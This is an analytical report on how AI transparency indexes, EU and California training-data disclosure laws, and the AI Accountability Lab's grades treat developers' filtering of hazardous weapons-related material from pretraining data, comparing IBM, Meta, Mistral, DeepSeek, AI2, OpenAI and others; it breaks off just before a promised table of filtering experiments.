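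Mozilla now also favours degrees of openness. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026), Mark Surman describes a framework that treats data, code, weights and documentation separately and deliberately sets no single correct level of openness. This describes a model like Llama more accurately than a pass or fail would, but a government or buyer has to decide for itself how much data disclosure is enough.

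The Open Source Initiative may yet change its requirement. Two years after publishing the definition, it held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

### Filtering in the criteria

All four openness schemes mention the processing or filtering of data in some form, but none has a criterion for removing hazardous material.

| Scheme | Where filtering comes in |
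|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | The filtering approach is one example of the detail that can earn level 1 |
| European Open Source AI Index | A published filtering method is one of four disclosures that can satisfy the data criterion |
| Open Source Initiative's definition | The description of the data must cover filtering methods |
| Model Openness Framework | The code that prepared the data is one of the components a developer can release |

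The Open Source Initiative's requirement is the strictest, because a developer can't meet it without explaining its filters. The other schemes let a developer earn credit in other ways. Under all four, explaining how it removed duplicates or pornography would count as much as explaining how it removed weapons-related text. Level 3 on the Artificial Analysis scale doesn't mention filtering. OLMo's top grade shows that people can get the data, but not what AI2 removed from it.

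The best-known safety rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. A panel of independent experts gives each company a letter grade. The July 2025 edition graded seven companies using 33 indicators on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and whistleblower protection. Meta received a D. The edition did not cover AI2, BigScience or Mistral.

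That edition barely covers training data. The closest indicator concerns user privacy, including whether companies train on people's conversations. Another concerns whether a model's safeguards can survive further training by users. Hazard filtering is one way to achieve that, so a developer that filtered an open-weight model might score better, but the indicator doesn't cover what the developer removed before training. A company could get a good grade from the panel without disclosing anything about its pretraining data, and AI2's unusually full disclosure would do little to raise its grade.

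## How legally required training-data summaries are graded

The Index and the openness ratings depend on what developers choose to publish, but two laws now require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary of training content, and California's AB 2013 requires similar documentation for generative AI systems. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin ("the Lab") grades the EU summaries but not the Californian ones.

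### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains who must publish a summary and provides the form. Everyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has to complete it, including providers of free and open-source models, whom the AI Act exempts from some other duties. If a company becomes the provider of a new model by modifying someone else's, its summary needs to cover only the data it added.

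The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until a year later. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so it doesn't have to publish a summary for that model yet.

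The form has three parts. The first covers the provider, the model, the languages in the data and the amount of data. Providers can give the amount by ticking one of three ranges, and for text the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The second part covers sources:

| Type of data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones (over 3 per cent of the public data of that type), and a general description of the rest |
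| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| Crawled websites | The crawlers' names, purposes and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other products, and which products |
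| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else | A description in words |

Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

The third part covers data processing. A provider must describe how it respected opt-outs from data mining by website owners and publishers, and give a "general description" of how it avoided or removed content illegal under EU law. The Commission mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and the unauthorised use of intellectual property. It explicitly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. Providers can add other information about processing in an optional box.

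Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for weakening the group's proposals, which included exact figures for dataset size and composition and much more disclosure about licensed data. The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets and that the Act requires only a summary. Both points are fair, but the result is that the EU would have required IBM to disclose less about its licensors than it voluntarily disclosed to the Index.

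The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but the Commission says it won't check whether specific content was in the training data. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI).

### What California requires, and Meta's answer

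AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems, free or paid, that have been released since the start of 2022 and are available to the public in California. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), counts anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer. It exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

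California's *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their own websites, covering twelve categories of information. Meta uses headings that match these categories on its page *AI at Meta: Transparency about our training data*, but doesn't mention the law there.

| Required category | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Public data, licensed data and Meta's own products; no outside source named |
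| 2. How the data serves the system's purpose | Breadth and quality, awareness of context, and continuous improvement |
| 3. Number of data points | Generally "trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Mostly unlabelled text, images, audio and video |
| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Depends on the data and the applicable law |
| 6. Purchased or licensed data | Some |
| 7. Personal information | May include names and other details people share |
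| 8. Aggregate consumer information | May include it |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Removing duplicates and low-quality content, de-identifying data, and "privacy and safety safeguards" |
| 10. Collection period | Ongoing |
| 11. Dates of first use | No single date |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes, for example to add labels or fill gaps |

Several of these answers contain little information. For instance, the law requires a developer to disclose whether its datasets include any copyrighted material, and Meta replied that the status depends on the data. Meta also gives one set of answers for all its generative AI, including the models it lets others download, so a reader can't tell which answers apply to Llama 4 and which to its newer models.

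It isn't clear that Meta has broken the law. *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, a guide from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that AB 2013 doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary must be, what the penalties are, or how the law will be enforced.

### How the Lab turns a summary into two grades

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe the Lab's method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They turned the EU form into 242 questions, such as whether the provider names every crawler it used. An evaluator marks each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the mark by a weight from 1 to 25. A second person then checks the marks. The evaluator and the checker recorded no disagreements over the first five summaries, but they worked together, so this is weaker evidence of reliability than the Index's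 agreement rates.

Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency mark, while accessibility and comprehension count towards a separate usefulness mark. The Lab converts each mark to a percentage and a letter, with no overall grade:

| A+ | A | B+ | B | C+ | C | D+ | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95+ | 90+ | 80+ | 75+ | 60+ | 50+ | 40+ | 25+ | under 25 |

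The weights reflect the team's judgement of how much each piece of information matters. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) lists all the weights, which add up to 1,893 points for a summary to which every question applies. Crawled data accounts for 566 of these points, or 30 per cent, including 100 for the list of crawled domains. The removal of illegal content is worth 60 points, about 3 per cent.

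The evaluators leave out questions that don't apply, so a developer with less to disclose can do well with a short summary. The EU form requires very little information about licensed data, and Bria AI, which says it trained its image model Bria 3.2 only on such data, earned a B+ and an A. The evaluators also count optional boxes as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that disclose more than they must. A mediocre grade therefore doesn't prove that a provider broke the law, though Blankvoort and colleagues regard low-quality summaries as potential breaches.

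The correctness marks need particular caution because the evaluators assume that a provider's statements are true unless the summary itself gives them reason for doubt. This is understandable, since outsiders can't see most of the data, but it lets a provider earn full marks for correctness on a claim that nobody has checked.

The Lab also has ties to the raters in the previous section. Mozilla funded the work and employs Gahntz, and Blankvoort works on the European Open Source AI Index.

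### Muse Spark's marks, step by step

In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab graded version 2 of Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark, a closed model Meta had released that April. The written notes in the Lab's evaluation, *Muse Spark* (2026), mistakenly name a Microsoft model, MAI-Image-2. The grades belong to Muse Spark, because the evaluation's title, provider and model link are all for Meta's model, and the Lab's overview lists the same two grades for Muse Spark but a different transparency grade for MAI-Image-2.

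The data processing section is a good example because it includes the removal of illegal content. Of its 17 questions, the Lab seems to have treated five questions about optional information as not applicable. The points below are calculated from the published weights and percentages.

| Quality | Points | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0 of 18 | 0 |
| Completeness | 10.5 of 18 | 58.3 |
| Consistency | 3 of 3 | 100 |
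| Correctness | 36 of 36 | 100 |
| Transparency for this section | 49.5 of 75 | 66.0 |
| Accessibility | 7.5 of 15 | 50 |
| Comprehension | 33 of 69 | 47.8 |
| Usefulness for this section | 40.5 of 84 | 48.2 |

The Lab then adds up the points from all eight sections and divides the total by the maximum possible. Muse Spark scores 53.61 per cent for transparency, a C, and 48.64 per cent for usefulness, a D+.

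In their paper, Blankvoort and colleagues describe a different last step, averaging the section percentages. That would give Muse Spark about 59 per cent and 57 per cent, and raise its usefulness grade to a C. The published marks follow the website's method, which gives more weight to crawled data, where Meta did badly. Meta listed no domains and referred readers to its page about crawlers. It also named no public datasets, and in that box it repeated the Llama 4 model card's passage about data sources almost word for word.

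Meta's whole answer on illegal content is two sentences. It says that it used methods such as cleaning, filtering, summarisation and ratings, and that it takes "proactive measures" to keep illegal content out. It doesn't say what the measures are or what kinds of illegal content they cover. This earned 45 of the 60 points:

- 7.5 of 15 for describing any measures
- 15 of 15 for describing them understandably
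- 15 of 15 for accuracy, which the Lab had no means of checking
- 7.5 of 15 for keeping to the subject

### Grades for open-weight developers

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page lists 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. This selection includes the main open-weight developers, with Muse Spark for comparison.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
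| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Google | Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B), Small 4, Large 3 | C | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark (closed) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |
| IBM | Granite 4.0 H, 4.1 and 4.2 | No summary found | No summary found |
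| OpenAI | gpt-oss | No summary found | No summary found |

Blankvoort and colleagues graded Phi-4 on a file called "Data Summary" because the file resembled the official form, though Microsoft never presented it as its EU summary.

IBM's result is the most surprising, because it earned all 20 data points on the Index in 2025, yet the Lab couldn't find the summaries it thinks IBM must publish for its newer models. IBM may have published them somewhere hard to find, since the Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary and has had trouble finding documents that do exist.

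AI2 and BigScience appear on neither the list of graded summaries nor the list of missing ones. The Lab looks for models that come from a commercial organisation or form part of a commercial activity, which may be why AI2's OLMo is absent.

Mistral's summaries received identical grades, but the scores varied between the parts of each summary. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for Ministral 3 3B 40 per cent for transparency on crawled data and 100 per cent on data processing. In the data processing section, Mistral AI says it chooses public datasets whose makers have already screened out "illegal and harmful content", then uses its own filters and safety classifiers to remove any remaining illegal content. The section earned all 60 points on illegal content, by the same calculation as for Muse Spark. It doesn't mention weapons, dangerous biology or any other hazardous knowledge.

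The most common grades are in the C range for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives some of the reasons. None of the providers the lab had assessed by 7 August had disclosed which websites they crawled. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain methods to filter illegal content, which doesn't establish whether it used them. xAI's section on illegal content describes no relevant measures, not even against child abuse material.

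### Orr's objection, and the case for the laws

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why its makers included it, or how anyone could challenge their choices. People build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, each of which affects later ones, but they tend to document the process as if it had been orderly. This makes it hard for readers to see where the makers could have chosen differently. Orr thinks more detailed disclosure of the same kind would not solve this problem.

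Orr's main example is web crawling. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers find pages or which they collect first. Earlier research found that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A list of domains would show which sites the crawlers collected, but not how they prioritised them.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) also doubts that disclosure rules achieve their aims, drawing on the record of nutrition labels. It distinguishes between problems with what the rules specify, how they are enforced, and whether disclosure changes anything. Orr focuses mainly on the first, but some of the vagueness Orr criticises looks more like an enforcement problem. California already requires developers to explain how their data serves a system's purpose and why they processed it, but Meta gave reasons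 so general that they could apply to almost any model.

Orr's argument is also weaker for some readers, such as an author who wants to know whether a company copied a book. That author needs to know what was in the dataset more than the company's reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly defends the summaries by saying they will help rightsholders judge whether a provider met the conditions for lawful data mining. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* compares AB 2013 with other consumer protection laws, which let people make informed decisions about what they use. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court as compelled speech and a threat to its trade secrets. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and Orr reports that the company is appealing.

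The best evidence for the laws is what developers published once the laws required it. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. All six now have graded summaries. Mistral, whose policy was not to discuss its training data, has disclosed a modest amount of information about Ministral 3 3B. It says the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with sources that included Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), and that Mistral Medium 3 generated some of the synthetic data.

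### Neither law asks about hazard filtering

Neither law requires a developer to disclose whether it removed material that could help someone build a weapon.

The EU form covers only illegal content, which could include some weapons instructions, such as a bomb-making manual written for terrorists. A published paper on how a virus spreads between hosts is normally legal, even if it might help an attacker, so a developer could keep every such paper and still complete the form honestly. The AI Act has separate rules on assessing and reducing risks from the most advanced models, but they don't add a question about hazardous data to the public summary.

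California's ninth category is broader, because it covers any data cleaning and the purpose of that cleaning. A developer that filtered out hazardous biology would have to disclose that in some form, but a phrase like Meta's "safety safeguards" might be enough. The category doesn't require developers to disclose that they did no hazard filtering.

The Lab's marking could even discourage a provider from volunteering the information in the most obvious place. One of its four questions on illegal content, worth 15 points, is about whether the provider kept to the subject and left out data selection practices. A provider that described a filter for legal but dangerous research there could lose some of those points. It could use the optional box instead, where the Lab offers three points in total.

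## What the points for data filtering reward

In 2023 and 2024, the Index team gave developers one point out of 100 for describing a filter for harmful content. In 2025, it replaced that question with three broader ones about how developers process their data, worth one point each. A developer can earn all of these points without looking for or removing weapons-related material.

### The harmful-content question of 2023 and 2024

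The first two editions had an indicator named "harmful data filtration". For data that a developer had "filtered to remove harmful content", the team asked, "is there a description of the associated filter?" *IBM* (2024), Stanford CRFM's transparency report for IBM's Granite model, includes the scoring note, which begins, "Such harmful content might relate to violence or child sexual abuse material."

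The team would also award the point "if the developer reports that it does not perform any harmful data filtration". A developer that checked every image against a list of known abuse material and one that checked nothing could therefore both score 1, as long as they disclosed it. The notes for data curation and data augmentation contain similar exceptions.

Giving credit for having no filter can make sense, because a developer can have good reasons to leave offensive text in its data, and it is useful for outsiders to know that it did. Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources* includes a copy of the original indicators with the research behind them. For this indicator it lists two papers, one on C4, a large collection of web text, and one on how the age, quality and toxicity of training data affect a model. The C4 paper found that filtering with a list of banned words disproportionately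 removed text by and about minorities.

But this makes the score hard to use for anyone worried about weapons. A score of 1 could mean the developer had a filter or had none, and readers had to check the written answer to find out which. A score of 0 usually meant the developer had neither described a filter nor denied having one.

The note's two examples were not exhaustive, so a developer that described a filter for biological weapons material would presumably have earned the same point as one that described a list of swear words. The team didn't ask how much material the filter removed or missed.

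### The three processing questions of 2025

The table gives the current questions and shortened versions of the team's example answers, both from Stanford CRFM's 2025 report on IBM.

| Indicator | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing methods | "What are the methods the developer uses to process acquired data", so as "to determine the data directly used in building the model?" | Removing leftover web-page code, removing duplicates, keeping only English text, removing child sexual abuse imagery, removing overlap with evaluation tests, and cutting text into tokens |
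| Data processing purpose | "For each data processing method, what is its primary purpose?" | Removing data that is low-quality, personal, copyrighted, irrelevant to the product or toxic; making evaluations more reliable; preparing data for training |
| Data processing techniques | "For each data processing method, how does the developer implement the method?" | An in-house search pattern, a classifier trained on Wikipedia, or a comparison with a database of known child abuse images |

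Wan and colleagues say they created this group partly by merging older indicators on data and data mitigations, and that they added the question about implementation. The new questions are better in one respect. In 2024, developers could earn the filtration point just by describing the filter. Now they must also explain why they use each method and how it works, and they can lose a point for leaving out the technical details.

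The drawback is that no question is specifically about harmful content any more. A developer that removes only duplicates and text in unwanted languages earns all three points if it describes those two steps properly, even if it doesn't mention that it left everything else in. The notes for these indicators also lack the old exception for developers that report having no harmful-content filter, so a developer gains nothing by disclosing that it doesn't have one.

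The team requires developers to disclose all the methods they use, so a developer that filtered for hazards without disclosing it would, in principle, be breaking that rule. But the scorers see only what a developer has written or published, so they would have no obvious way of noticing. The rule also doesn't help with a developer that never had a hazard filter, because it has nothing to disclose.

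None of the example answers mentions weapons. The most serious material they mention is child abuse imagery, which the law already requires developers to keep out of their data. "Toxic" data here normally means abusive or offensive text, although a reader could easily take it to include instructions for making poisons.

### Mitigation points begin after pretraining

A developer that removes dangerous biology from its training data gets no credit for it under the 2025 Index's five indicators on model mitigations, which are steps to make a model less risky. Four of the indicators cover only "post-training mitigations", which the scoring note defines as "interventions implemented by the developer during the post-training phase", and hazard filtering happens before pretraining. The fifth covers measures against theft of the model's weights.

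Another five indicators cover even later protections, such as defences against adversarial attacks, for people who use the model or build products with it.

Wan and colleagues did consider biological weapons. They mention that several companies had found they needed mitigations to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before release. Bioweapons also appear in their example answers about which risks a developer considers, how it tests for them, how it reduces them, and what level of risk would delay a release. In one example, an imaginary developer uses training on human preferences to make its model less likely to give information about bioweapons. In another, the success rate of attacks that seek help with designing bioweapons falls from 62 per cent to 12 per cent after post-training.

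That last example shows that the team wants test results from before and after post-training for the indicator on whether mitigations work. The equivalent test for hazard filtering is to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, as *Deep Ignorance* did. If a developer published such a comparison for its flagship model, it would be good evidence that the filter worked, but it would not meet the indicator's terms.

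This matters most for open-weight models, because users can train away post-training safeguards. At least under mitigations, the Index gives open-weight developers credit for describing those safeguards but not for describing data filtering, which is more durable.

The exceptions in the notes are stranger still, because they let a developer earn the points for listing its mitigations and for measuring their effect by reporting that it does not mitigate risk "in this way". The exceptions for the other two post-training indicators apply only if the developer reports that it does not mitigate risk at all. The scorers applied this distinction to IBM. They gave it the point for measuring effects because it explained why it doesn't test its models before safety training, but refused it the point for reproducible tests of those effects.

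Read literally, these rules would give all four points to a developer that admitted doing nothing about risk. A developer that relied entirely on hazard filtering could truthfully claim only two, because it does mitigate risk, but not after training. The scorers might well be more lenient with a developer that explained its situation, but the rules were clearly not written with pretraining filters in mind.

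### IBM's filter for hate, abuse and profanity

IBM earned the filtration point in 2024 by citing a section of its technical report that describes a filter for hate, abuse and profanity. The scorers accepted this without comment. IBM had already published the description, so it disclosed nothing new to earn the point.

This is harmful-content filtering in a narrow sense, and the point awarded for it isn't evidence about whether IBM filtered out material on weapons. IBM had sensible reasons to want the filter, since it sells Granite to businesses that don't want a model to insult their customers.

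IBM cited the same section of its report for another point, on data curation. It also cited its copyright filtering for the indicator on copyrighted data, but the scorers gave it no point there because they could not tell whether the data contained copyrighted material. For harmful content, they required IBM to describe its filter but not to report what remained after filtering.

In 2025 IBM gave much fuller answers and earned all three processing points. It described eight steps, two of which concern harmful content:

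- IBM removes data from websites on a blocklist, which it compiles from addresses known to share pirated or harmful content.
- It filters out malware, along with any text that its classifiers flag as hate, abuse or profanity.

The other six steps cover software licences, extracting text from web pages and PDFs, languages, duplicates, quality, and the scoring of examples used to teach the model to follow instructions.

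IBM describes its quality filter much more precisely than its filters for harmful content. It gives exact limits for the quality filter, which rejects documents with a symbol-to-word ratio above 10 per cent, for example. It reports no threshold or error rate for the offensive-language filter. It names only the software toolkit used for the malware filter, but the toolkit is public, so an outsider could investigate further.

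The malware filter comes closest to hazard filtering. Removing malicious code might make a model slightly worse at writing it, which would reduce a dangerous capability. IBM doesn't claim this, and says the step is meant to remove "potentially toxic or harmful content". Scanning for malicious files is also a routine precaution for software from the internet. The scan wouldn't remove a well-written article on how to break into a computer system, because the article contains no malware.

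The website blocklist could cover sites with weapons instructions. IBM doesn't list the addresses in its answer or explain what it counts as harmful, so readers can't tell from the answer whether the blocklist includes such sites.

IBM, the highest-scoring developer in the history of the Index, doesn't name any biological, chemical or nuclear hazard in its answers on data processing, risks and mitigations. It lists seven risks: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. "Harmful information" might include weapons, but IBM doesn't mention them. It earned all five points for risks with this list, the test results for each category, and details of its outside testers. IBM also says it would hold back a model that averaged less than 0.8 on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions covering the same seven categories.

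### StarCoder, BLOOMZ and Llama 2

StarCoder earned every upstream point in 2024, so it must have earned the one for harmful-content filtering. BigCode could have earned that point by describing a filter or by reporting that it had none, and the score alone doesn't show which. The likely hazards are also different for this model. According to Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), the training data included 783 gigabytes of code in 86 programming languages, which makes malicious software a more obvious concern than virology.

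BLOOMZ probably earned the point in 2023, since it missed only one of the seven data points that any company earned. BigScience's paper on the base model, BLOOM, describes filters that removed spam, including pornographic spam, and other text not written by people for people. BigScience deliberately didn't use these filters to select documents by subject, and left that to the people who chose the sources. Such filters would let through a genuine scientific paper on any topic.

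Meta's disclosure for Llama 2 is the best illustration of the rule. In its Llama 2 paper, the company explained that it had applied no additional filtering to the pretraining data because it wanted the model to be useful for tasks such as recognising hate speech, and wanted to avoid accidentally erasing some groups of people from the data. Under the scoring note, a statement like this is enough for the point, so Meta could earn the same credit as IBM for the opposite policy. Llama 2 earned four points for data in 2023, but that total doesn't show whether this point was among them.

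Meta's reasons concern offensive language and the representation of different groups, and have little bearing on whether to keep instructions for making nerve agents. But "no additional filtering" covers hazardous material too, so a careful reader could infer from the Llama 2 paper, though not from any score, that Meta had probably not used a dedicated filter to remove such material from the data.

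### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral in 2025

DeepSeek earned two of the three processing points for R1. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it automatically removes hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible infringements of other people's rights. It also tries to remove personal information, and it uses software and human reviewers to look for bias. The scorers withheld the third point because DeepSeek did not explain how any of this works.

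Two points was fairly generous. The methods indicator requires disclosing all the methods, and DeepSeek's answer doesn't mention removing duplicates, a standard step for a large collection of web text. The scorers wrote that the "general methods and purposes" were clear, which is a lower standard. Of the categories DeepSeek lists, violence is the closest to weapons. A filter for violence would probably catch threats and graphic descriptions, but there is no reason to expect it to catch a chemistry paper.

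DeepSeek has fewer points than Meta for acquiring data and describing its properties, but when processing is included, each company has five of the 20 points for data.

Alibaba earned no points for data processing, even though it had published some details about Qwen 3. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the model's technical report, in which the company says it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training data by educational value, field, domain and safety to help it filter and combine the data. Alibaba then ran experiments on small models to choose the data mixture document by document, whereas earlier work had mostly adjusted whole sources.

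A developer with labels like these could filter out hazardous material quite easily, for instance by dropping documents labelled as both virology and unsafe. Nothing in Alibaba's answer shows that it did this, and Alibaba doesn't explain what "safety" means here or whether it removed documents with poor safety labels. The scorers decided that Alibaba had not described its specific methods, and on that point the zero seems fair. But we can't conclude from the zero that Alibaba filtered less than DeepSeek, because DeepSeek earned its higher score with a short list of categories, and Alibaba may have written less about a more elaborate system.

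Meta left all three answers blank for Llama 4. It wrote its own report that year, so the blanks can't be due to a search that missed something. Meta's statement about Llama 2, released two years earlier, had been relatively frank, so Llama 4 users had less information about filtering than Llama 2 users did.

Mistral AI scored zero for Medium 3 because its policy is not to discuss training data, a reason the scorers cited for each of the three indicators, so this zero, too, reflects a lack of disclosure. Mistral later said it had filtered the data for Ministral 3 3B, but it gave the Index team no way of knowing whether it had done the same for Medium 3.

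The table lists the answers. One point was available in 2023 and 2024, and three were available in 2025. A dash means the score doesn't show the answer.

| Developer and model | Edition | Points | Filter described | Weapons hazard named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, BLOOMZ | 2023 | Probably 1 | Spam, including pornographic spam | No |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 0 or 1 | None; Meta reported no additional filtering | No |
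| IBM, Granite | 2024 | 1 | Hate, abuse and profanity | No |
| BigCode, StarCoder | 2024 | 1 | – | – |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 2025 | 3 | Hate, abuse, profanity, malware and blocked websites | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2025 | 2 | Hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and infringement | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2025 | 0 | Safety labels, with no account of what Alibaba removed | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 2025 | 0 | None | No |
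| Mistral, Medium 3 | 2025 | 0 | None | No |

### The most that filtering can add to a score

Before 2025, a developer could earn one point out of 100 by describing its harmful-content filter. IBM also cited its filter for the data curation point, but a developer could earn that point by describing other steps or by reporting that it did no further curation. Since 2025, describing a filter can count toward at most three points, which also cover everything else a developer does to its data.

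For hazard filtering the true figure is lower, because a developer can earn the same three points without it. Consider four imaginary developers under the 2025 rules:

| What the developer did | What it published | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Removed duplicates and nothing else | Methods, purposes and techniques | 3 |
| Removed duplicates and bioweapons material | Methods, purposes and techniques | 3 |
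| Removed duplicates and bioweapons material | Methods and purposes only | 2 |
| Removed duplicates and bioweapons material | Nothing | 0 |

The developer that left the dangerous material in scores at least as well as the three that took it out. Hazard filtering could even lose a developer a point. Each extra filter is another method to explain, and a company might reasonably hesitate to publish the exact terms and thresholds it uses to find bioweapons material, in case they help someone work out what the filter missed. *Deep Ignorance* was released with its filtering code, so this concern doesn't always prevent publication. A company that withheld those details would get two points out of three, like DeepSeek.

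Three points also make little difference to most totals. Without them, IBM would have scored 92 in 2025 and still finished 20 points ahead of Writer. They affect the ranking only when two developers' scores are very close. DeepSeek scored 32 and Meta 31, but DeepSeek would have finished below Meta without the two processing points it received for a brief account of how it handles hate speech, pornography, spam, bias and personal information.

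## Whether a high score shows that hazardous material was removed

A high transparency score doesn't show that a developer removed hazardous material from its training data. IBM earned every data-related point in the 2025 Index and AI2 publishes its training data, but neither describes a filter for weapons-related knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed very little about their data, yet both have published accounts of such a filter.

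### Five developers compared

The table orders five developers by their 2025 points for data acquisition and data properties. AI2 has no Index score, but it belongs near the top because outsiders can download its data.

| Developer | Data points (of 17) | Published account of a hazard filter |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 17 | None |
| AI2 | Not scored | None |
| Anthropic | 3 | An experiment, with results |
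| DeepSeek | 3 | None |
| OpenAI | 1 | A short statement about gpt-oss |

AI2's account is the easiest to check because anyone can compare it with the data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on AI2's OLMo 3 models, describes how the team cut 252.6 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. It dropped pages from known spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or not in English, and finally duplicates. It also removed scientific PDFs containing sensitive personal information, about 5 per cent of those left at that stage. None of these steps targets weapons-related knowledge. *Dolma* (2024) describes an earlier corpus, which AI2 filtered using classifiers for hate speech and "not safe for work" content. Those classifiers would also let a virology paper through.

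AI2 deliberately included more science in the OLMo 3 pretraining mix. Scientific PDFs supply 805 billion tokens, or 13.6 per cent of the mix, and the team gave science and technology a much larger share of the web text than they have on the web itself. This makes sense for a research model, but it means the corpus almost certainly contains a lot of published work on viruses and toxins.

O'Brien and colleagues tested an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B, on biothreat-related knowledge. It got 58 per cent of the hard-to-guess questions right, compared with 43 per cent for the unfiltered model they had trained. They think OLMo did better mainly because AI2 trained it on far more data. One would expect this result from a model without a hazard filter, although a test score can't prove there was none.

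OpenAI's single data point is for o3, a closed model. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that the Index has never scored. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", and reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues add that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half. They don't report how much text the CBRN filters removed or how often the filters made mistakes.

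Anthropic has published much more detail, but about an experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data without the CBRN material their classifier had found. They don't say whether any released Claude model was trained on data filtered this way. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from several developers, including Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, that mention filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. They found that none of these documents gave precise details of what the developer removed, how, how much, or whether the filter worked.

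DeepSeek earned as few of these points as Anthropic, and the Index team found only filters for material such as hate speech and pornography in DeepSeek's public documents. A low score therefore doesn't show that a developer filtered out hazardous material either.

IBM's score shows that a developer can get full marks for data without describing a hazard filter. IBM could have a filter that it didn't mention, but it probably doesn't, because the Index's criteria call for all processing methods and IBM listed eight steps.

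Five cases can't show whether low-scoring developers filter for hazards more often than high-scoring ones. These developers are in the comparison because they have published something relevant, and a developer that filters without telling anyone would look the same as one that doesn't filter. The Index also scored different models, o3 and Claude 4, from those in the published filtering accounts, which cover gpt-oss and Anthropic's experimental models.

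Hazard filtering may also be more common than these documents suggest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that most leading AI companies do some basic safety filtering of their data. If so, several of the companies that scored very few points for data transparency probably filter something, though "basic" filtering may not cover weapons.

OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to filter that IBM and AI2 may feel less strongly, because they build some of the most capable models and have formal policies on biological and chemical risks. They also compete fiercely and have reasons to keep their data secret. A company with both motives could filter hazards and score low on transparency without either causing the other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered for hazards and still released their data, code and models, which shows that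 filtering doesn't require secrecy.

### What hazard filters achieved in experiments

A developer that filtered for hazards may still not have removed much dangerous knowledge from its model. In experiments so far, the effect of filtering has ranged from large to not visible. A model that guessed would score 25 per cent in the first two rows.

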